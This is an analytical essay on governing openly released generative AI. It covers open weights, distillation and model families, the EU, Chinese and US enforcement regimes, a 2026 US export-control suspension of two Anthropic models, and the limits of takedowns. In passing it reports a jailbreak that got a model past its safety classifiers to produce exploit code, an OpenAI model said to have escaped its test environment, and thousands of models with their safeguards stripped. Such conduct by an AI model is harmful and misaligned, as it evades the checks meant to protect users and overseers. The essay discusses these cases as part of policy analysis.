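# Designing international governance for generative AI when models are openly released and help produce their successors

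## What "fit for purpose" asks of generative AI governance

Generative AI produces text, images, sound, video or computer code in response to a request. Governing it means deciding what its developers and users may do, and so far states have done most of that work, each under its own law. *3 essential features of global generative AI governance*, a short essay by Kong, Wu and Liu that the World Economic Forum published in November 2023, argues that national rules will not suffice. In its view, a global mechanism that is "fit for purpose" would have to cope with differences between national rules, the mixed incentives of the parties, and AI's "open-source and self-generative nature". The last of these presents most of the difficulty, but the essay explains it least.

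Kong and colleagues began by comparing three regulators. In their account, the United States trusted industry to know its own business. The Biden administration had obtained voluntary commitments from seven leading AI companies and then issued an executive order, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would set common standards. The weakness of this approach was that it relied on the good faith of a few dominant firms. The European Union was building on its data protection law. Its AI Act would regulate products according to risk, with few requirements for spam filters and many for biometric identification, but its central regulator might be too slow to keep up with the technology. China had extended oversight duties like those in its Cybersecurity Law to providers of generative AI. Kong and colleagues thought this approach might appeal to developing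 countries because the state can pace the spread of AI to suit a national plan, though it might also limit experimentation.

The comparison is rough in places. For instance, it lists the "Committee on Artificial Intelligence" under the EU, whereas the World Economic Forum's *Generative AI Governance* (2024) places it at the Council of Europe, a separate organisation. The broad contrast is still useful because the three systems are based on different ideas of whom to trust.

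From the comparison they drew four minimum features, although the headline mentions three. A global mechanism should uphold standards of safety, human dignity and equity, bridge regulatory differences, represent a wide range of countries, technical backgrounds and economic circumstances, and operate "on open-sourced premises". By this last feature they seem to have meant something like GitHub, where programmers store code, propose changes to one another's work and keep a record of every version. They suggested that such a platform might suit AI better than a body that meets at intervals to monitor and report, although much would depend on who had the power to approve changes.

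This is incomplete as a specification. Safety, dignity and equity are goals, diverse representation concerns who takes part, and openness is a way of working. Only bridging regulatory differences is a task, and it could mean anything from recognising each other's test results to writing a single world law. A committee could have all four features and still be unable to do anything about a dangerous model.

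Kong and colleagues also shift between two uses of "open source", applying it to the models when they discuss AI's open-source nature and to the rule-maker when they call for open-sourced premises. Neither kind of openness implies the other. A body could publish every draft and vote while ordering developers to keep their models closed, and a secretive committee could let developers release every model openly.

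### Weights, training and degrees of openness

Only some developers publish their models, and what they publish varies, so AI is not inherently open-source. These differences depend on how people make a model.

A generative model is a neural network, made up of layers of small, connected processing units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, which is set during training. In pre-training, the most expensive stage, the developer runs enormous quantities of text or images through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual quantity at trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), typically from the internet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), pre-training takes weeks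 or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more selective set of examples, such as radiological images, and shifts the weights a little further. Developers use it to make a model good at a particular kind of work and to make it refuse harmful requests. Running the model, which engineers call inference, applies the weights to a request to produce an answer, without changing them.

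All that spending produces a model that can be copied as a file. Anyone with a copy can run it on good enough hardware, without the training data or the hundreds of millions spent on training. They can also fine-tune it however they like, for example to work better in a neglected language or to refuse fewer requests. The company's other protections may not come with the file. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system in which OpenAI combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. A filter built into such a system has no effect on a model running on someone else's machine.

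Bengio and colleagues place the ways of sharing a model on a scale from fully closed to fully open. Models in the first four rows below are usually called closed.

| Access | What outsiders can do | Who can hold the weights | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | The developer | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted | Use the model through a particular app | The developer | Midjourney v7 |
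| Programming interface | Build the model into their own software | The developer | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Interface with fine-tuning | Adapt the model to their own needs | The developer | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | Download, run and alter the model | Anyone | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code under a restrictive licence | Also study the training, within the licence | Anyone | BLOOM (BigScience) |
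| Fully open | The same, with no restrictions on use | Anyone | OLMo (Ai2) |

People often call the fifth row "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a definition of that term, objects. In ordinary software, open source means that anyone may read the code, change it and pass it on. Model weights are hard to read. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* contrasts large language models with the Linux kernel, which humans wrote, and which developers can study line by line and anyone can rebuild reliably from its source. A large language model acquires its behaviour in training, and even its creators have trouble repeating the process exactly. The Initiative therefore asks developers to share the weights, the software used to prepare the data and train the model, all the training data they may legally share, and a detailed description of the rest of the data. When volunteers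 tried the definition on real models, OLMo, Pythia and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not.

Some critics find even this too lax, arguing that nobody can properly reproduce or inspect a model without all of its data. The Initiative replies that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and exclude it from fields like medicine, where the law often forbids sharing records. The digital ministers of the G7 (2026), a group of large advanced economies, defined a category for each position. "Open Source AI with Open Data" includes the full training data, while "Open Source AI" may leave out data that its makers cannot legally or technically share. The two less open categories are "Open Weights AI", which provides the weights and the code to run them under an unrestricted licence, and "Weights Available AI", whose licence limits commercial use, territory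 or purpose. The document is not binding, and the ministers conceded that the terms remain contested.

For a regulator, the important distinction is between the fourth and fifth rows of the table. Training data and code matter to anyone who wants to audit a model or learn from it, and a licence matters to a company that can be sued. But the model file runs equally well for people who ignore the licence, and the developer cannot take it back once they have it. Eiras and colleagues, who think the benefits of open release outweigh its risks, count this among its drawbacks.

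At present, the developer mostly decides whether a model crosses that line. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) examined practice in the EU, the United States, China, Britain and international forums, and reports no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release advanced models openly. The decision matters more because open-weight models are capable. Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of them on prominent tests.

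### Four meanings of "self-generative"

Kong and colleagues never define "self-generative". The word could refer to at least four things, which pose quite different problems for a regulator.

"Generative" may mean only that models produce content no person wrote. This is true of every generative system by definition, and is not a matter of degree. It already sets AI apart from most things that governments license. A censor can watch a film before its release, but nobody can read in advance everything a model will write, because each request may produce something new. Testers have to sample a model's outputs and infer how it will behave. Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap", in which test results before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave in use.

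Models also commonly help produce successors by generating output that is used to train them. Developers use synthetic data, which software generates in place of collected examples, to save human labour after pre-training. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the answers of a stronger "teacher". DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used the reasoning of its R1 model to fine-tune its V3 model, reportedly for about $10,000, excluding pre-training. Other researchers have distilled models using as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Distillation requires an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself push the best models further, but it does spread their abilities. It also works on closed models, so a company may guard its weights perfectly and still let others copy some of the model's abilities from its answers. Models vary in how much they derive from other models, and outsiders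 will often be unable to determine the extent.

Third, people can turn one model into many. They can fine-tune it, compress it (quantization), attach a small trained component (an adapter), or merge it with other models by blending their weights. Merging can be as simple as choosing the proportions, according to *Model Merging* (2026), and an ordinary user can do it on consumer hardware; roughly 30 per cent of the models on one public leaderboard were made by merging.

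*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced such descent across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them. In one example, IBM's language model Granite 3.1 had eighteen direct offspring, five of them fine-tuned versions and the rest compressed copies. Only two of the eighteen had offspring of their own, yet the family came to 147 models over five generations. As models were passed down, their licences tended to drift from restrictive toward permissive, sometimes in breach of the original terms, and their documentation tended to get shorter. A third of all the models had no descriptive document.

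The largest families are far bigger. In a 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, the open-weight family of the Chinese company Alibaba, with some 180 to 210 new ones arriving each day. Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba puts the figure above 300,000. The two may well be counting different things, but so large a gap suggests that nobody keeps a complete register. Most use, however, stays close to the source. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), models two or more steps removed from an original account for only 7 per cent of downloads. What the first developer does therefore still matters a good deal, though it does not determine what the descendants will be like.

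Somebody chose to make each model in these families, so "self-generative" describes them poorly. The term is more accurate in its fourth sense, where AI helps to develop and run AI. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser, and software that lets it plan and act with little supervision. It can also hand tasks to other agents. Bengio and colleagues describe agents that write software and carry out research, and cite an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks agents can complete doubles about every seven months. That evidence ends in December 2025, and agents have taken on longer work since.

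AI systems can help produce their successors to varying degrees, and the degree should be measured by how much of the work from idea to finished model happens without a human decision. At the extreme, a system would design, train and release its own successor. Present systems are well short of that, but they have moved towards it, and a rule written for one degree of automation may not fit the next.

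### What states cannot do alone

International cooperation takes time and resources, and many AI problems do not need it. A state can on its own punish a fraudster who used a model, fine a company that sells a defective service on its territory, or pay for a testing laboratory. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) examines where cooperation is worthwhile. It considers four reasons to cooperate: harm crosses borders; companies can escape strict rules by moving to a state with lax ones; some governments lack the means to govern AI; and compatible rules are easier for everyone to work with. Of nine policy areas, it finds a strong case for internationalising five: oversight of the firms that provide computing power, tracing where content came from, evaluating models, monitoring incidents, and protocols for managing risk. The case is weaker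 or mixed for data privacy, the origins of training data, the distribution of chips, and the reduction of bias.

Publishing weights is not one of the nine, but by the same reasoning it ought to rank high. A file published lawfully in one country is soon available in others, and a developer who may not publish at home has a reason to do so from abroad. A government without the staff to test models has to accept whatever models arrive. Derivatives make this harder, since a merged model can combine models from several countries that differ on what developers owe the public.

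But this does not mean that a world body could do better. Like a state, it could not recall a published file, and if it merely repeated the work of national regulators, it would add expense and delay. Its designers need to know which tasks it would perform that states cannot perform alone before they ask who should sit on it or how openly it should work.

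## How governments enforce AI rules today

A government that wants a company to change a product has to take five steps, whether the product is a car, a drug or a language model. Each step depends on an assumption.

1. Identify a provider. Someone made the product or put it on the market, and the regulator can find out who.
2. Reach the provider legally. The provider has staff, assets or customers in the country, or wants them.
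3. Observe the product. The regulator can test what people are actually using, and the product stays the same long enough for the test to mean something.
4. Order a change. The provider still controls the product and is able to obey.
5. Confirm the change. The regulator can see that the old version has gone out of use.

A car recall meets these conditions fairly well. The car carries its maker's name, the maker wants to keep selling in the country, and faulty brakes will fail the same test each time. Owners take their cars to a garage, which keeps a record. A model that runs only on its developer's servers also meets most of the conditions, and the developer can replace it for everybody at once, without waiting for owners to bring anything in. But a failure at any step can make the other steps ineffective. For example, the power to impose enormous fines is of little use to a regulator who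 cannot tell which companies have broken the rules.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules for "general-purpose AI models". This legal category originated with the Act, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). The category covers any model that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks, however the provider puts it on the market, so the Act still applies to a developer who publishes the model's weights.

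Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires model providers to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which covers dangers such as major accidents, help with making biological or chemical weapons, and loss of human control over the model. Their providers must test them, including by attacking them as an adversary would, reduce the risks they find, keep the models secure, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

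A model falls into this higher tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single addition or multiplication, and the total is called training compute. Engineers often estimate it by multiplying the number of weights by the number of training tokens and then by six. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, but they can test for dangerous abilities only once there is a model to test. Because the threshold only creates a presumption, a provider may argue that its model is less risky than its size suggests, and the Commission may place a smaller model in the higher tier.

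The Act treats some open models more leniently. Article 53 exempts providers from the documentation duties if they publish a model's weights, along with information about its architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. Licences that forbid some uses do not qualify, and neither do models with systemic risk. Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, unless their models are open and fall below the systemic-risk tier. These exemptions spare small developers a lot of paperwork, but the second may leave the AI Office without a contact in the EU for a small open model from abroad. However, someone who modifies a model heavily enough can become a provider.

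Providers have had to follow these rules since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In the meantime, according to the European Commission, the AI Office gathered information and discussed compliance with providers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the powers the office has had since then: it can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require providers to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An evaluation can extend to the source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis service, includes withdrawing a model from the EU market among the new powers.

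On paper, these powers cover all five steps. Developers of the most advanced models must identify themselves to the Commission when they know they are building one. The rules apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and the AI Office can fine a company just for refusing to answer its questions, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. If the Office orders a change to a hosted model, it can evaluate the model again afterwards.

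Observation depends more on trust, because developers test their own models. Schwab and colleagues found that even the detailed European rules don't require outside testers. The AI Office can bring in its own testers, and it has hired METR, an independent evaluator, to support its methods for assessing loss-of-control risk. Most of the technical detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, whose signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, but it may propose its own approach to complying, and the AI Office must then judge whether that approach is adequate.

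It is also unclear how far a European order would change a model elsewhere. After the EU passed its data protection law, many companies rebuilt their systems to comply and used them everywhere. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that AI is different, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the European paperwork only for European customers. They also cite a reply that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that making a separate model for each market would cost too much. The reply seems stronger when a company must retrain a model than when it can comply by filing a report or adding a filter only in Europe.

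The EU amended the Act just before enforcement began. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It kept the August date for general-purpose models but postponed many duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. It also removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity, which would have allowed the Commission to apply the Code to non-signatories.

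In other respects, the Omnibus strengthened the AI Office. When one company makes both a model and the system built on it, the Office alone now oversees the system, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). Such companies report serious incidents directly to the Office instead of through national authorities, which still oversee most other AI systems. The Omnibus also set 2 December 2026 as the start date for a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

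Regulators had already acted against such images under a different law. In January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into the social network X over pictures made with its Grok tool, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission used the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. X was easy to identify, and it controlled both the tool and the site where the pictures appeared.

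### China and the United States

China regulates generative AI mainly as a service. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, issued in 2023, apply to anyone who uses the technology to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, even if someone else trained the model. The provider is responsible for the content. If it finds illegal content, it must stop generating it, take it down, adjust the model to prevent a repetition, and report to the authorities. Providers of services that could sway public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Officials may ask how the model was trained, and they can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules.

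This makes providers easy to identify and gives officials considerable power over them. The Measures cover services built on both open and closed models, but *Beyond the Binary* found that they deal mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing for unexpected abilities. The Measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a laboratory that runs even a highly capable downloaded model for its own staff is not a provider under these rules.

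In the United States, federal oversight of advanced models has been largely voluntary. President Biden's 2023 executive order included reporting requirements for their developers, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Trump's order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary mechanism for companies to work with the government on releases. In July, after an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment, two members of Congress introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act", which would let the government shut AI systems down, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

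Some state laws go further. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The largest developers of these models must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, which can seek civil penalties if they do not. The law relies on disclosure and does not let California order a model off the market, a power the EU has.

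In June 2026 the federal government nevertheless took two leading models off the market within hours, using a law written for exports.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of how the dispute began. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The government learned of the researchers' report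 on these findings.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence for any export or transfer of the two models to a foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique uncovered a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It added that testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a "universal" jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic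 agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading company could release anything.

The government's supporters thought Anthropic was putting its product before safety. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

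Anthropic's later tests support its account of the danger. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. But the company ran these tests after the order and had an obvious interest in the result. The law used for the order did not require the government to publish its evidence, so outsiders had little they could use to check either side's claims.

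The legal basis was also contested. The department relied on its power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about goods that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use these grounds for a licence requirement covering every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

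A more basic question was whether letting someone use a model counts as an export. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer and never sees the weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a stretch to call this a release. The department had explained in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not count. The deemed export rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, although an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it with effort. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, in which the department treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules. Congress was meanwhile considering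 a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the rules did not yet cover it.

Two arguments support restricting foreign access. The first is that foreign laboratories can acquire some of a model's abilities by training on its answers, a practice called distillation that Anthropic itself had complained about. The second comes from Rozenshtein, a law professor, who notes that export regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include tools for cyberattacks. An answer that explains how to build such a tool might therefore qualify. This would support a control on dangerous answers, but it would support cutting off every foreign user only if Anthropic's filters could not be relied on to block those answers, which was in dispute. Rozenshtein thinks export law best fits the weights themselves,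 although controlling them would not affect ordinary users, who never receive them.

According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside but dropped the case once access returned. The courts therefore did not decide whether the order should stand.

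On 26 June the department let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the licence requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused more harmless requests from programmers. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

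Most of the enforcement chain worked very well. The government knew to write to Anthropic, an American company that controlled the servers the model ran on. Anthropic could obey within hours, and anyone with an account could confirm that it had. It could also repair the safeguard for every user at once. Observation was much weaker, since the parties never publicly agreed on how dangerous the model was, and no standard existed for how severe a jailbreak had to be before the government stepped in. Anthropic has since begun drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score jailbreaks by how much ability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into real attacks, and how easily others could find them.

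The order concerned foreigners, but Americans also lost access. Governments do not always need a formal order to restrict access. During the dispute, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A state can evidently exert a great deal of control over a closed model when the developer is located within its reach, but most countries have no such developer.

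### Countries without a leading developer

Schwab and colleagues examined what nineteen countries and the EU have done instead. None of them is home to a developer that has trained a model above California's 10^26 threshold. The group, which they call "middle powers", includes Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. France and Canada have developers, Mistral AI and Cohere, but outside estimates put both below the threshold.

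Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers, with help from AI models, read each jurisdiction's laws, official guidance, national strategies and pending bills. They recorded every provision on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents, and noted where they had searched and found nothing. Outside experts checked the results. The study describes written rules and cannot show whether anyone follows them. It leaves out defence and national security, so it would miss orders like the one in June. Its categories also draw heavily on the EU's AI Act, which partly explains why the EU scores best.

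Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions address at least three of the four subjects, but only 22 per cent of the provisions are binding. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, six are in binding law, and only two of those impose requirements on the company that built the model. One is in the EU's AI Act and the other is in South Korea's, which also uses a compute threshold. Ninety of the 136 allow or require organisations to assess themselves. Eleven jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the most active, tests models that companies choose to submit and cannot require changes to them.

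Reporting rules are no better. Ten of the twenty governments have no rule of their own requiring serious incidents to be reported, though EU law covers France and Germany. Outside the EU, no developer has a binding duty to report them. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to share the results with a named authority. In terms of the five steps, many of these governments have no dependable way to observe a model, so they would rarely know when to order a change.

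The prohibitions have a similar weakness, in that many don't say how a breach would be detected. The researchers found 127 prohibitions, of which 90 concern how people use AI, 24 what it can do, and 13 the harm that results. Of the 39 absolute bans, which allow no exceptions, 27 named no way of detecting a breach. Conditional bans more often included one, because they usually belong to systems of regulation that already have inspectors. Prohibitions of any kind that did provide for detection most often relied on the regulated company to monitor itself.

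Some of the 27 prohibitions that name no detection mechanism may still be useful. Many are in criminal statutes, which police can enforce by responding to complaints, as they do with theft. That may work for a faked sexual image, since the victim has reason to come forward, but it is a poor way to discover that a model can help someone make a pathogen, because the complaint would come only after someone had been harmed. The study also found few prohibitions on the grave dangers that campaigners for international "red lines" most want to rule out, with one on helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on offensive cyber abilities. No prohibition stated how capable a model had to be for the prohibition to apply.

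The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whom Schwab and colleagues cite as a sceptic, argues that middle powers cannot do much to constrain the leading developers and should concentrate on how people use AI at home. Schwab and colleagues are more hopeful, and think countries can close many of these gaps without waiting for an international agreement. A country with a large enough market could make incident reports a condition of selling there, but it would have less leverage if its citizens could get the same model from a developer that was not selling them anything.

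## What publishing a model's weights takes out of a regulator's reach

If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 before the Commerce Department's letter arrived, the company could still have switched off its own servers, but anyone who had downloaded the weights could have kept using the model, in the United States or abroad. The classifier that Anthropic trained during the dispute would have restrained only users who chose to install it. No later order could have changed this, because copying a file is easy and need not leave a record.

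Publishing a model's weights is irreversible in practice. But a regulator keeps some powers after the release, and regains others when a company starts offering the model to customers.

### From upload to use

| Stage | What the regulator loses | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer uploads the weights to a hosting site | Little, until somebody downloads them | Order the developer or the site to remove the page |
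| Other people post copies or compressed versions | Recall through a single order | Ask each site to remove each copy |
| Someone saves the file privately | Recall and compulsory updates | Warn people and offer a better version |
| That person runs it on their own machine | Logs of use, and the ability to refuse a user | Punish the person for harm they cause |
| A company runs it for paying customers | Control through the original developer | Order the company to keep logs, refuse users or replace the model |
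| A business builds it into a product | Easy knowledge of which model is inside | Hold the business responsible for the product |

A model's provider can be hard to identify from the start. Hugging Face (2026) attributes about half of all downloads on its site to models from individuals or scattered groups with no clear home country. A regulator might know which file is dangerous but have no one to contact except the site.

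How much a regulator loses at the fourth stage depends on the size of the model. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes each. Compressed to half a byte each, they still take up more than 330 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Most people who want to use a model that large have to go through a company with suitable machines. A similarly compressed model with 8 billion weights needs about 4 gigabytes and will run on a laptop. According to The Strategist, an Australian policy site, people with no technical background can set up a local model in minutes, even one stripped of its safeguards, and it is then nearly impossible to monitor.

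Companies that run open-weight models for others restore some of the lost control. They have accounts and payment records, and they can block a customer or install a corrected version for all their customers, much as Anthropic did. But they don't need the developer's permission to run a model, and a customer turned away by one company can try another. The Strategist describes hosts that accept cryptocurrency and advertise that they keep no logs. A regulator can act against such a host at home but would need another government's help to act against one abroad.

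### Italy's order against DeepSeek

DeepSeek offered R1 through an app and a website, and also published the weights. An order from Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, dealt with the app and website (*Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*). On 28 January 2025 the authority had asked the two Chinese companies behind the service how they handled personal data. They replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, had removed the app from Italian app stores, and were not subject to European data protection law.

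The authority found that the app had indeed gone from the Apple and Google stores, but the website still worked, and people who had already registered could log in. It concluded that the companies were offering a service to people in Italy and so came under EU law wherever they were based. They had no representative in the EU, they kept users' data in China, and their privacy policy, available only in English, left out information that the law requires. On 30 January the authority ordered them to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. If they disobeyed, they could face fines and criminal penalties.

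The order covers personal data processed in the "DeepSeek service" and does not mention the weights. This was reasonable given the authority's concerns. A hospital in Milan that ran R1 on its own computers would not have to send DeepSeek anything, so the complaint about storage in China would not arise. If the hospital mishandled its patients' records, the authority could act against it, because the hospital is in Italy and has duties under the same law. Businesses that download a model from abroad are still subject to local law, and they may take on more of the responsibility because there is no foreign service provider to share it.

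The order would have been much less useful against a danger in the model itself. If R1 had been unusually good at helping people write malicious software, blocking the website would have stopped casual users but left every downloaded copy unaffected. A US government evaluation found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. That figure is global, so it doesn't show whether Italians obeyed the order, which did not forbid downloading. It does suggest that a dispute over the app had little effect on the spread of the models.

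### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

A regulator might hope to do better by going to the hosting site. The history of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model that generates images from text, gives some idea of what that can achieve. Runway, a New York company, created it with funding from Stability AI, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024).

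In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION, a huge index of online images used to train image generators, contained links to sexual images of children. The organisation behind LAION withdrew the index immediately. Eight months later, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, it released a cleaned version with more than 2,000 links deleted. The cleaned version could help future models, but deleting a training image does not alter the weights of models already trained on it. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, said that the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". His report had named an old, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for making explicit images.

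That version stayed on Hugging Face until 29 August 2024, when Runway removed it. The company called this a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained. Days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, had asked Runway why the model was still public.

Copies soon replaced it. A community account on Hugging Face posted the model under almost the same name and last updated the page on 7 September, nine days after the removal. In November 2025 the page showed 2.36 million downloads. Some of these were probably automatic, from software that fetches the file whenever it starts on a new machine, so far fewer people may have been involved. The commercial host DeepInfra was still offering the model in September 2025.

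Another copy shows why a site would find it hard to remove them all. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* describes one of its files as "hash-identical" to Runway's. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical. A hosting site could hash every upload and automatically refuse any that matched a banned model. But Comfy-Org also offers a second file, which stores the same weights with less precision. It makes much the same pictures but has a completely different hash. Compression and fine-tuning also change the hash, so a site that wanted to catch altered copies would have to compare the weights themselves or test how the models behave.

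Runway's withdrawal was voluntary, however, and the company gave maintenance as its reason, so it is weak evidence of what Hugging Face could do under a legal order. The site can disable pages. Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)* records an earlier dispute over whether Runway had the right to publish one of its models. Staff marked the page as contested, waited for a formal legal request, and reserved the right to take the page down. A law that specified when hosts must act, and required them to look for copies, would probably have removed more copies of Stable Diffusion than Runway did by deleting one page.

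Files also move between sites. Under pressure from payment processors, Civitai, another site for sharing image models, announced that it would ban models designed to recreate real people's likenesses. It gave uploaders a short time before removing the models. Users organised on the chat service Discord to save what they could, and more than 5,000 of the banned models ended up on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The payment companies changed one site's rules without legislation, but the advance notice gave people the time and motive to make copies. A regulator planning a takedown would do better to approach the main sites together, without announcing it beforehand.

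Much of the copying of released models is routine. 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, searched Hugging Face for models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. Between January 2024 and March 2026 it found 3,471 such models and 8,164 compressed versions of them, or 2.4 for each altered model. The people who compressed the models were mostly not the ones who had altered them, and the two groups apparently did not coordinate. Removing an altered model therefore leaves its compressed versions in place, often on other accounts and sometimes on other sites, and the researchers conclude that the models persist whatever happens to the original page.

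Their figures are also somewhat encouraging for regulators, because just three accounts had made 52 per cent of the compressed versions. One of the three, responsible for 11 per cent, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. Use of models in general is even more concentrated. About 200 models, 0.01 per cent of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly half of its downloads, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. A host that carefully examined only those 200 would cover much of ordinary use. Taking a model down can make it harder to find and keep it out of the software that people install by default, which helps somewhat against casual misuse. It does much less against a determined person, who needs only one surviving copy.

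### R1 1776 and Chinese content rules

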